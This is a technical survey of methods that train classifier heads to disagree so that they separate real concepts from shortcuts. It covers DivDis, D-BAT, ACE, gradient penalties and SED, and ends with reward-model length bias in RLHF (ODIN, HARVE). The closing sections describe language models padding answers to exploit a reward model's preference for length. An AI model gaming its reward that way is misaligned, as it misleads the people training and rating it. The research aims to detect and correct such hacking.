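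The same arithmetic gives the loss of the right pair at other mix rates, with both animals and both kinds of exception equally common:

| Mix rate | Mutual information (DivDis) | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.2 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 3.1 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The loss scales differ between methods, so only values within a column are comparable. The DivDis loss is lowest at a single intermediate mix rate, the D-BAT loss is lowest at the far end of the range, and the ACE loss is lowest at every mix rate where its bound holds.

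### When the true concepts minimise the loss

Daniels and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for two heads and two classes. They call a disagreement loss "proper" if heads that give the true answers for both concepts reach its lowest possible value. The term comes from forecasting, where a scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

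DivDis is proper only when the two concepts are statistically independent in the target data. For two-class concepts this is the same as requiring the mix rate to equal

$$r^* = P(C_1{=}0)\,P(C_2{=}1) + P(C_1{=}1)\,P(C_2{=}0),$$

which is how often two independent concepts with those class proportions would differ. It is 0.5 when the classes are balanced, but real data often aren't. In the celebrity portraits, the target data built with a mix rate of 0.5 have an $r^*$ of 0.59. The two figures coincide in the version with a mix rate of 0.75. "Half the examples should differ" is therefore only a rule of thumb for DivDis.

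D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1, since its loss reaches zero only if the heads differ on every target example. ACE is proper whenever the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than that kind's true share. Heads that give the true answers rank the examples perfectly, so every example on the list for each kind belongs there and the loss is zero. If a bound is too high, its list is longer than the number of examples that belong on it, so it includes at least one wrong example and the loss is positive.

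The ACE proof ranks the whole dataset at once, but training ranks one batch at a time. Suppose cows on sand make up 10% of the target data and the engineers set the bound for that kind at 10%. A batch of 64 then has a list of six, but by chance about 37% of batches contain fewer than six cows on sand. So in practice, a bound equal to the true rate is slightly too high.

Properness is necessary in the sense that a perfect search for the lowest loss would never return the true pair if another pair scored lower. It isn't sufficient, because other pairs can tie with the true one. Ordinary training is proper, since the true concepts fit the source labels perfectly, but two copies of the background classifier fit them equally well. An ACE bound of zero is also proper on every dataset, but it doesn't separate the heads. Even with the correct bound of 0.2, heads that disagree on 20 dark photographs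 get the same loss as heads that disagree on the 20 that break the shortcut, provided both pairs fit the source labels. The network's own biases and the labels then determine which of the tied pairs training finds.

The propositions also cover only the disagreement loss, not the loss on source labels, which limits what they show about D-BAT. In the worked example with a weight of 0.1, the second model still labels cows on grass correctly with 93% confidence and disagrees with the background classifier on all 20 exceptions. It classifies all four groups correctly, even though the disagreement loss is far from proper at a mix rate of 0.2.

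Pagliardini and colleagues showed that D-BAT can work at mix rates below 1. They trained two models on images of a digit stacked on a car or truck, with unlabelled data in which the digit was random (a mix rate of about 0.5). The better model reached 73.3% accuracy, while ordinary training stayed at chance. With coats and dresses in place of the vehicles, the better model reached 94.8%. On ten classes of randomly coloured digits, where the mix rate is about 0.9, it reached 90.2%.

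### Changing the mix rate on the plane

Benoit and colleagues worked out how the mix rate affects what the second model learns. They used the plane task from the previous section, with straight boundaries through the centre, vertical for the true rule and horizontal for the shortcut. They assumed the first model had learned the shortcut and trained a second model against it. They also built DivDis-Seq, a sequential version of DivDis, so that it would differ from D-BAT only in its loss.

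Their Proposition 1 gives the second model at two mix rates:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the true rule | a diagonal boundary |
| 0.5 | the shortcut with its answers reversed | the true rule |

In between, the DivDis-Seq boundary rotates steadily. It has to agree with the shortcut on exactly half of the unlabelled points, and working out the areas gives its angle $\beta$ from the horizontal:

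$$\beta = 90^\circ - \arctan\frac{2r - 1}{r}.$$

This angle is 45° at a mix rate of 1, about 56° at 0.75 and 90° at 0.5. All of these boundaries classify the labelled points perfectly, so accuracy on source data does not show that the second model has learned a mixture of the two coordinates.

The D-BAT result at a mix rate of 0.5 is odd because the shortcut is right on every labelled point, so the reversed shortcut mislabels all of them. The proof assumes that models output only probabilities of 0 or 1. At this mix rate, some unlabelled points lie in the same quadrants as the labelled ones. If the second model agrees with the first on even one of these points, the disagreement loss is $-\log 0$, which is infinite. Only the reversed shortcut avoids this, so Benoit and colleagues conclude that D-BAT selects it whatever the training loss and the value of $\alpha$.

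That conclusion requires the training loss to stay finite, as it would if it counted errors. D-BAT uses cross-entropy, under which a model that is certain and wrong about a labelled point also has an infinite loss. Both candidates then have infinite total loss, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either. When the probabilities are short of certainty, $\alpha$ determines which candidate has the lower total loss. If the first model is certain, the reversed shortcut has a lower loss than the true rule when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/(1-r)$, which is 2 at a mix rate of 0.5. This is the same threshold as in the worked example. Benoit and colleagues note that, outside the idealised case, the result needs a large enough $\alpha$.

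Their trained models behaved this way. As the mix rate fell from 1 to 0.5, the D-BAT boundary rotated from the true rule towards the reversed shortcut. Taken literally, the proof implies a sudden jump as soon as the mix rate drops below 1. They attribute the gradual change to the finite sample of unlabelled points. Replacing the straight lines with small neural networks gave the same pattern. D-BAT misclassified labelled points at mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, while DivDis-Seq did not. Ordinary DivDis, which trains both heads together, recovered the shortcut and the true rule at 0.5 but missed the true rule at 1.

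The proposition does not cover mix rates below 0.5. At those rates the true rule differs from the shortcut on fewer than half of the points, so neither full disagreement nor independence matches the relationship between them. The example with 20 exceptions in 100 photographs falls in this range, as would any new setting where the shortcut still usually works.

### The same test on images

Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate on images of a digit stacked with a car or truck. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on balanced images, in which the digit gives no information about the vehicle. They assumed that someone would always pick the better head, so the results measure only whether a good head existed.

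D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. At other mix rates, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. All the methods necessarily approached chance as the mix rate neared zero. The pattern was similar for images of digits with coats and dresses.

In these runs they set the disagreement weights high, at 5 for D-BAT and 50 for both versions of DivDis, to see what happens when the heads fully optimise disagreement. A weight of 5 is above the threshold at which D-BAT should start to mislabel source data at a mix rate of 0.5, so the weight could have caused some of its loss of accuracy. To check, they used balanced labelled images to pick the best weight separately for each mix rate. The pattern hardly changed, and larger weights generally gave better accuracy, probably because a small weight prevents mislabelling but also weakens the training signal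 to disagree on images where the heads should differ.

The effect was much smaller on the celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the intended concept and gender as the shortcut:

| Mix rate | D-BAT accuracy | DivDis-Seq accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best where the theory predicts, but its result fell by less than two percentage points at the other method's best point. With no exceptions in the unlabelled target data, results fell by 10 to 13 points. On these portraits, having some exceptions in the unlabelled data mattered far more than choosing the right loss for them. These figures are averages over all portraits, so differences on small groups such as blond men could be larger.

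### Six datasets at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues ran the fullest comparison, which covered DivDis, D-BAT and two versions of ACE, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. They built target data with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each of six datasets: the plane task, two sets of stacked images, the bird photographs, the celebrity portraits and a set of sentence pairs. For the sentence pairs, the heads had to recognise when one sentence contradicts the other, and the shortcut was the presence of words such as "never". The two concepts were completely correlated in all the source data, and the main measure was accuracy on both concepts relative to ordinary training.

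ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when its bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. Those two methods were sensitive to the mix rate in the way the propositions suggest.

A separate experiment shows that a valid bound can still lower accuracy if it is too low. It used the standard bird photographs, whose source data include a few exceptions and whose target data have a mix rate of about 0.5. ACE reached 70.9% worst-group accuracy with a bound of 0.5, but only 53.9% with a bound of 0.1, although the latter figure varied widely between runs. Ordinary training reached 51.1%. Lowering the bound also reduced the second head's accuracy on the background from 90.7% to 74.0%. DivDis, near its own best mix rate, had a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%.

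A bound that is too high did less harm than Proposition 3 might suggest. On the birds, portraits and sentence pairs, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy across the range of mix rates, even though the bound was too high for mix rates of 0.1 and 0.25. This is probably partly because ACE raises the bound gradually during training. An improper loss can evidently still train good heads if they separate correctly before the bound becomes too high.

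Some choices in the comparison may have favoured ACE. Daniels and colleagues tuned the weight of each disagreement loss once per dataset, at that dataset's default mix rate, and kept it for the other mix rates. They report that the best settings varied little in early trials, but they also expect D-BAT's best weight to depend on the mix rate. For ACE, they used separate lists on the three balanced datasets and pooled lists on the three unbalanced ones. Someone with unlabelled data would have to guess which kind of list to use.

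The default mix rates were mostly close to 0.5, where DivDis performs best. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on stacked images whose target data had no correlation between digit and vehicle, and on their version of the plane task, both at a mix rate of 0.5. Its accuracy on these tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on target data with only a few exceptions.

### Estimating the mix rate

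Besides having a wider range, ACE has a loss that can help to estimate the mix rate. Each list's loss is averaged over its examples, so it should not depend much on the list's length as long as the bound holds. In the worked example, the loss per list is 0.02 at bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, then jumps to 1.6 at 0.3 and rises to 2.3 at 0.4 and 2.8 at 0.5. The mix rate is 0.2, the last bound before the jump.

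Daniels and colleagues turn this into a procedure.

1. Train ACE many times with different bounds, varying both the total and the share assigned to the rarer kind of disagreement.
2. Measure the loss of each run on held-out data, using labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples.
3. Fit a smooth estimate of how this validation loss changes with the bounds.
4. Choose the highest bound whose validation loss is still low, which they define as within the 20th percentile.

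The validation loss was a very strong signal of the mix rate on the two sets of stacked images, but only a moderately strong one on the bird photographs and the portraits. The arithmetic above holds the heads fixed, whereas the procedure retrains them at every bound. When the bound is too high, retrained heads may disagree about some other feature, which would make the jump less sharp. Real photographs have more such features than stacked digits do.

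No step of the procedure uses target labels, but the 20% cut-off depends on them indirectly. Daniels and colleagues chose it knowing the true mix rates and the test performance, which they call oracle information. They describe the choice as ad hoc and leave testing it on other datasets and models to future work. They also define the cut-off inconsistently, as the 20th percentile in one place and as 20% of the range of validation loss in another, which can select different bounds. The results on the four datasets therefore show that the validation loss contains information about the mix rate, but they don't provide a tested rule for inferring the rate from the loss.

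A small labelled sample gives a cruder estimate of the mix rate. If an ordinarily trained classifier has learned only the shortcut, its error rate on the target data equals the mix rate. With 100 randomly chosen target photographs and a true rate of 0.2, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, accurate enough to set a cautious bound of 0.1. The sample has to be random, because selecting photographs on which the heads disagree would make the estimate too high. The estimate will be too low if the classifier has learned a mixture of the two features and gets some of the exceptions right.

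Benoit and colleagues suggest two other responses. One is to combine the DivDis and D-BAT losses in proportions that depend on an estimate of the mix rate. This might help at mix rates between 0.5 and 1, but less below 0.5, where both losses encourage too much disagreement. The other is to collect unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on the background could gather photographs of cows in deserts and camels in meadows, which would bring the mix rate close to 1 and make D-BAT a natural choice. An engineer with no particular feature in mind wouldn't know which photographs to gather. ACE with a low bound is then safer in theory, though the bird results show that this caution can remove most of the benefit.

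## Separating features without data from the new setting

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabelled photographs in which the animal sometimes appears without its usual background. Without such photographs, training can't simply reward the classifiers for giving different answers, because when two classifiers disagree about a labelled picture, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers have therefore tried comparing how the classifiers respond to small changes in the input, making substitutes for the missing photographs, and comparing the networks' internal features.

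### Penalising aligned gradients

A classifier's input gradient measures how much its output would change with a small increase in any one input number, such as the brightness of a pixel. In a photograph of a cow on grass, an animal classifier's gradient should be large on the cow, and a background classifier's should be large on the grass. The gradients can differ in this way even when both classifiers label the photograph correctly.

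Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, turned this into a training penalty. They call classifiers $f$ and $g$ locally independent at an input $x$ if the small change to $x$ that most increases $g$ leaves $f$ unchanged. That change is a step of size $\epsilon$ along the gradient of $g$, and its effect on $f$ is approximately

$$f(x + \epsilon \nabla g(x)) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla g(x).$$

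The effect is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them, averaged over the training data and added to the usual loss on the labels. If small random noise is added to $x$, the mutual information between the resulting changes in $f$ and $g$ is $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 - \cos^2)$, which is zero for perpendicular gradients. Like the DivDis loss, the penalty measures independence, but in a tiny neighbourhood of each labelled example rather than across the target data.

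On the plane task, the penalty gives the right pair without any target points, whatever the mix rate. The straight boundaries that fit the labels span exactly 90 degrees, from vertical to horizontal, so the only perpendicular pair is the vertical boundary and the horizontal one.

But the result depends on how the inputs encode the concepts. Suppose the first input were the sum of the two coordinates and the second were the vertical coordinate alone. The gradients of the same two classifiers would then have a squared cosine of 0.5, so the method would penalise the correct pair. The penalty suits concepts that depend on separate inputs, such as an animal and its surroundings in different parts of a picture.

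Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on ensembles, combining the members' predictions. They trained on the half of each dataset closest to its centre and tested on the outer half. On radar data, the area under the curve rose from 0.87 for ordinary ensembles to 0.96 with the penalty, but there was little or no gain on three of the five datasets. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the penalty raised the area under the curve from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training records, but made no difference with the full dataset of about a million patient visits.

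Networks trained in the ordinary way linked high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, with a somewhat lower risk of death, which confused the two clinicians who looked at them. When Ross and colleagues applied the penalty, one network linked creatinine with a higher risk, as the clinicians expected. Comparing the networks showed that creatinine overlaps with other signs of kidney trouble in the records.

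### The collage experiment

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, used a similar penalty specifically to find features that ordinary training ignores. Their loss for a collection of classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_x \nabla g_i(x) \cdot \nabla g_j(x),$$

where each gradient is that of the score for the class the model predicts. The labels fix the models' answers at the training points, while the penalty gives them different slopes there. Their predictions therefore diverge as inputs move away from the training data. Since ordinary training already finds the simplest solution, a model that departs from it has to use something more complex.

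The dataset consists of collages of four images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, all four predict the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one type of image predictive and randomises the others, so a model's accuracy on that set shows whether it uses that type of image. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set, averaged over five runs.

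| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32 random seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 32 models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only that block predictive in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

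The 32 ordinary models all relied on the digit. With the penalty, a model that did well on one block was usually near chance on the others. It took a large collection to get models that used the harder blocks, because most still learned the easier ones. An engineer would then have to pick the right model from dozens, instead of choosing between two heads.

All the models had to be trained together. When Teney and colleagues trained them one after another, each new model switched to another pixel of the same digit and never reached the other blocks. Pagliardini and colleagues had the opposite experience with D-BAT, for which joint training was unstable. The difference probably comes from the target data. If the digit is random in the target images, two models that rely on different pixels of it still give the same answers, so switching pixels doesn't lower D-BAT's loss, though it does lower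 the gradient penalty.

The gains were smaller on real photographs. On pictures of six activities, each associated with a kind of place in the training photographs, the accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. Simply penalising large gradients gave 67.0%. The method trains without data from the new setting, but Teney and colleagues used labelled test data from that setting to choose the strength of every penalty, because they found no other reliable way to choose it.

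#### Reducing the number of models

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) examines why the penalty needs so many models. An image has very many perpendicular directions, and most correspond to changes that never occur in real pictures, such as one pixel brightening alone, so models can satisfy the penalty by each relying on one or a few pixels. With the squared-cosine version, even 1,024 models averaged 71.9% across the four test sets.

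To fix this, they add a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the directions in which real images vary. They learn those directions from unlabelled images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, or with a simpler linear method. They estimated that the collages had about 24 such directions. As few as four models then covered all four blocks, and results got worse with more than 24.

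Eight models averaged 76.2%. A further stage raised this to 84.8%, close to the 85.5% that the same design reached when trained on each block's own test conditions. In that stage, only the model most sensitive to a pixel receives its original value, and the others receive a random value taken from another image. The size of the improvement over the original method is less clear, because the 2022 paper reports an average of 64.2% for eight models with the original dot-product penalty, whereas the 2021 paper reported 73.7%.

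The autoencoder learned from both the training and test collages, including test collages in which the four blocks vary independently. The improved method therefore did use unlabelled target data in this experiment to learn which changes are realistic, but it did not train the models to disagree on that data.

It also helped with recognising tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on the fixed features of an existing network. The best reached 82.5% accuracy on images from a new hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training and 74.6% for the gradient penalty alone. The existing network had evidently extracted features that its own output layer did not use.

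The method that trains classifiers to have perpendicular gradients keeps the network body fixed, because a trainable body can copy one feature into several internal channels and let each classifier read a different copy. The gradients are then perpendicular, but every classifier still uses the same feature. DivDis and ACE don't have this restriction, because they compare the classifiers' predictions instead of their gradients.

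### Disagreeing on hard training examples

A different approach keeps the disagreement loss and looks for substitutes for the target data. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, apply D-BAT's loss to labelled training examples that the ensemble finds hard. Their method, SED, gives example $n$ the weight

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}},$$

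where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's cross-entropy on that example and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average over the batch. If the average is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.4. Early in training, when the average loss is high, all the weights tend to be small, so the members learn the task before they start to disagree. To save computation, each step applies the loss to one randomly chosen pair of members.

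This makes sense if the hard examples are exceptions to the shortcut, such as a few labelled cows on sand. If the correlation is complete, there are no such exceptions, and the hardest examples may only be blurry or oddly lit. The average weight equals $1/\bar{\ell}$, so it reaches 100 when the average loss falls to 0.01. Training would then strongly push members to disagree about cows on grass, even though the right heads agree on them.

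Rubinstein and colleagues tested SED on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a large pretrained network and trained only its last two layers. On ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions, a single model scored 44.7%. Averaging five SED members gave 48.7%, and averaging 50 gave 53.8%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool an earlier type of network, 50 SED members scored 50.6%, compared with 42.5% for 50 models trained with varied settings.

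These gains came from averaging. When Rubinstein and colleagues instead picked the best single member for each test set, SED only roughly matched the strongest baselines. The results don't show that any member had isolated a feature the others ignored.

It is also unclear how much the disagreement loss contributed. In a separate test, five members scored 48.1% on ImageNet-R when each step compared one random pair, but 44.9%, about the same as a single model, when each step compared all the pairs. Rubinstein and colleagues note that random pairing sometimes produces diversity even without the disagreement loss. With ResNet18, a smaller and older network, SED and an ordinary ensemble both scored 20.8%.

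More disagreement is not always better. In one setting, selected for detecting corrupted images, the five members gave five different answers on essentially every image, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 1%.

A test on the standard bird photographs is closer to the problem of separating concepts. With four members, the best one had these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Images used for disagreement | Best member | Average of members |
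|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT loss | separate validation set | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| SED | training set | 83.5% | 80.6% |
| DivDis | separate validation set | 87.2% | 78.3% |

SED needed no separate images, and its best member outperformed ordinary training, though DivDis's best member did better still. However, the few labelled exceptions to the shortcut in this dataset are likely to be among the hard examples. The test is therefore evidence that SED works when the shortcut is imperfectly correlated with the label, but it leaves open whether SED works when the correlation is complete.

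### Generated and blurred images

If nobody has photographs of cows on sand, it may be possible to generate them. Luca Scimeca and co-authors proposed this in 2023, using diffusion models, which learn to produce images by gradually removing noise. The ensemble learns to disagree on the generated images, so the method relies on the generator producing combinations of features missing from its own training images. If it only reproduced cows on grass and camels on sand, the mix rate would be zero, and disagreement on its images would push the right heads apart. An engineer who already knew the background was a shortcut would see this problem by inspecting a sample of the images, but one who didn't suspect the background might not notice.

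Blurring the training images requires fewer resources. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) used it for satellite images in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*. They attached five heads to a fixed network body and blurred each training image with a probability of 0.3. The loss trained the heads to predict the correct labels on clear images and rewarded them for giving different probabilities on blurred ones. Anumasa and colleagues chose blur after testing several corruptions on five independently trained networks, because it made the networks' predictions much less certain while preserving the scene's coarse layout.

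The aim was novelty detection, or recognising images unlike the training data so that a system can refuse to classify them. Three network bodies with five heads each had an area under the detection curve of 0.971 on one set of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.951 for the same design without the disagreement term and 0.948 for five complete networks. Accuracy on familiar images remained about 98%.

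For this purpose, the heads only need to disagree about strange images, whatever the reason. Anumasa and colleagues did not test whether different heads had learned different concepts, and blur seems poorly suited to testing this. A blurred photo of a cow on grass still shows both the cow and the grass, so the animal and background classifiers should agree about it. Blur could separate a head that uses fine detail from one that uses broad patches of colour, but this would match the intended division only by luck.

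### Forcing networks to use different internal features

David Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), starts from the networks' weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A standard decomposition splits that matrix into patterns, called singular vectors, ranked by how strongly the layer responds to each. Yunis treats the strongest patterns as the features the network has learned and prevents later networks from using them.

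1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each layer, add the three strongest input patterns to a matrix $V$ of forbidden directions.
3. Start again with new random weights. At every step, replace the gradient $G$ of the layer's weights with $G(I - VV^\top)$, which removes any part that lies along a forbidden direction, and remove those directions from the weights too.
4. Repeat, adding more directions each round.

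The test used Shah and colleagues' images, each of which stacks a digit and a vehicle, with the two completely correlated. To see which half a network used, Yunis swapped the digits between the two classes and left the vehicles and labels in place. Early networks then got nearly every image wrong, so they relied only on the digit. In later rounds this error fell below 50%, while swapping the vehicles instead produced an error above 70%. The later networks therefore relied more on the vehicle, although training used no target data.

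The separation was incomplete, since a pure vehicle classifier would get every image wrong once the vehicles were exchanged. Errors on ordinary held-out images also rose over the rounds. The first layer's patterns suggest that this happened because the networks, after losing the whole-digit patterns, turned to ever finer curves within the digit and used the vehicle only when little of the digit remained available. The method reaches a harder feature by exhausting the easier one, which may take many rounds.

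#### A loss based on similarity

The method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten networks on small ImageNet pictures, then trained a linear classifier on their combined internal features to sort a different set of images into 100 classes. Accuracy was 30.4%, hardly better than the 29.8% of an ordinary ensemble, and the members' internal features were about as similar as before. Yunis argues that a network can rearrange the same features among its internal channels, so that its weights avoid the forbidden directions while it still uses the same information.

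The next loss penalised similarity in a way that ignores such rearrangements. For a batch of images, let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' internal features, after subtracting the average of each column. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $M = YY^\top$ record how alike each network finds every pair of images. The measure, called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab} M_{ab}}{\lVert K \rVert\, \lVert M \rVert},$$

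where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the networks find the same pairs alike, however they order their channels. Each new network was trained to fit the labels while keeping its CKA with a randomly chosen earlier network low. This raised accuracy on the 100-class test to 35.7%.

The test shows that the ensemble extracted more useful information in total, but not that each network learned a different concept. When animal and background are completely correlated, the loss could even discourage this. If the final features of an animal network and a background network contained only the class, each network would produce the same features for all cows on grass, and the CKA between the networks would be 1. The loss can only separate them through variation within a class, such as differences between breeds or kinds of grass.

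The CKA similarity loss failed on language models. Yunis trained small models on simple children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. An ordinary ensemble had an average loss of 7.68, and ensembles trained with several versions of the CKA loss had losses of 7.69 to 7.72. The CKA loss made the models' internal features less similar, but the gradients of their prediction loss were as similar as before, which suggests that the models still computed much the same thing. Rewarding different predictions gave losses of 7.66 to 7.69, also within the variation between runs.

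### Two results on hard examples

Yunis also trained successive language models to focus more on words that an earlier model had predicted poorly or with uncertainty. The ensembles had losses of 7.65 to 7.66, which again was not a clear improvement. Yunis concludes that concentrating on hard examples either leads to the same solutions as ordinary ensembles or introduces new shortcuts. This appears to contradict the positive results for SED on ImageNet.

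However, Yunis trained every model to focus more on getting the difficult words right, which pushes them all towards the same answers, whereas SED trains its members to give different answers on the difficult photographs. Yunis did reward different predictions in a separate experiment, but across all words instead of only the difficult ones. SED also adjusted the last layers of a large pretrained network, while Yunis trained small models from scratch. SED brought no improvement with ResNet18, which suggests that the quality of the pretrained features may matter.

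Only the first half of Yunis's conclusion comes from these measurements. The warning about shortcuts is an argument about methods that repeatedly discard examples earlier models got right, leaving later models with less and less data to learn from. That argument is plausible, but the language experiments kept all the data, so they did not test it.

Both sets of experiments mainly measure how well a combined ensemble performs on unfamiliar data. An ensemble can improve because its members make different mistakes, even if they all use a mixture of the concept and the shortcut. The ImageNet gains and the language-model failures are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether hard examples can separate two concepts. A direct test would be to train SED on the stacked digits and vehicles and check each member on recombined images. Yunis points out that a network that uses only the digit makes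 no mistakes on that training set, so a method that looks for mistakes would find none.

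## Separating a shortcut that is named in advance

When engineers know what the shortcut is and can measure it, they can train one head to follow it and another to avoid it, instead of relying on unlabelled data to make the heads learn different features. One well-documented example is the length of chatbot answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to make language models more helpful. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, called a reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. Engineers then train the language model to write answers that score well. Raters tend to favour longer answers, so the reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut, and the language model can then raise its score by padding. In the test portion of OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations, raters preferred the longer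 answer in 66% of comparisons, so length only partly predicts preference. A program can measure length exactly by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

### ODIN: a quality head and a length head

*ODIN* (2024), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, describes a reward model with two linear heads on a shared network body. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quality head gives a score $r_Q(x, y)$ and the length head gives $r_L(x, y)$. Training applies the usual ranking loss to their sum, $r = r_Q + r_L$:

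$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns the gap between their scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE require every head to fit the labels, but here only the sum of the heads' scores has to fit them. If raters chose an answer mainly for its length, the quality head can score the other answer higher and the length head can make up the difference.

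The ranking loss doesn't determine how the heads divide the work, so a second term assigns length to one of them:

$$L_L = |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch. The lowest possible value is $-1$, when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head has no linear relation to it. The objective applies this term once to the preferred answers and once to the rejected ones. This matters because preferred answers are longer on average, so even a head that ignored length would show some correlation with it across both groups together.

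A third term, $L_O = |W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors to be perpendicular. This term alone would not separate the heads, for the same reason that perpendicular gradients don't separate classifiers on a trainable body. Shrinking the quality head's weights to zero would also satisfy the second and third terms, so the researchers normalise the weights. They add the terms to the ranking loss, each with a coefficient of 1.

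The length head is useful while the reward model trains because it accounts for the raters' preference for long answers. If it were kept during reinforcement learning, it would reward the language model for padding, so the researchers discard it and use only $r_Q$.

#### Experiments

They trained the reward models on 22,065 comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open language model.

| On test comparisons | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
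|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, preferred answer longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, preferred answer shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

They then used each reward model to train language models with two reinforcement learning algorithms, and GPT-4 compared the results with Vicuna's own answers on 300 prompts. GPT-4 also rates long answers more highly, so the fair comparison is between models whose answers are similar in length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best models trained with ODIN beat the best trained with the ordinary reward model, even though those had more tuning and extra measures such as a length penalty. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers when they rated answers at three matched lengths.

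Ignoring ties in length, the accuracy figures imply that the quality head scores the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for human raters. ODIN therefore removed less than half of the ordinary model's excess preference for length, even though the correlation with length was almost zero. This is possible because the correlation compares answers to different prompts. If difficult questions receive long answers with low scores, they can cancel out a preference for the longer answer within each pair.

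### What a zero correlation leaves in place

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes a different objection, that ODIN assumes a linear relation between length and reward when the actual relation is nonlinear. ODIN's near-zero rank correlation partly answers this objection, because rank correlation detects any steadily rising relation, even a nonlinear one. But neither linear nor rank correlation detects a preference for medium length. For example, both are zero if answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0.

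A correction can also fail on new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction raised one reward model's rank correlation with length from 0.369 to 0.441 when applied to data it was not fitted on.

Long answers also tend to be more elaborate and more confident, and a reward model can respond to those qualities directly. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, looked for such features inside eight reward models. They collected pairs in which a flawed answer closely matches a good one in length and structure, and kept those where the reward model preferred the flawed answer. For each type of flaw, the average difference between the two answers' internal features gives a "hacking direction". Their method subtracts these directions from the reward head's weights $w$, without retraining:

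$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the hacking directions span and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

To find out how much of this was general style, they computed a style direction from the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of a set of good answers. Although they defined it by length, it tracked length only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20 with the difference in token count within a pair. The pairs were closely matched, which probably lowers this figure because it leaves little variation in length to track.

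They then removed different parts of the hacking directions and measured how often the reward models preferred the good answer on the targeted flaws. The average before any removal was 62.0%.

| Direction removed | Average change |
|---|---|
| Style alone | −0.8 points |
| The rest of the hacking direction alone | +5.3 points |
| The whole hacking direction | +16.7 points |

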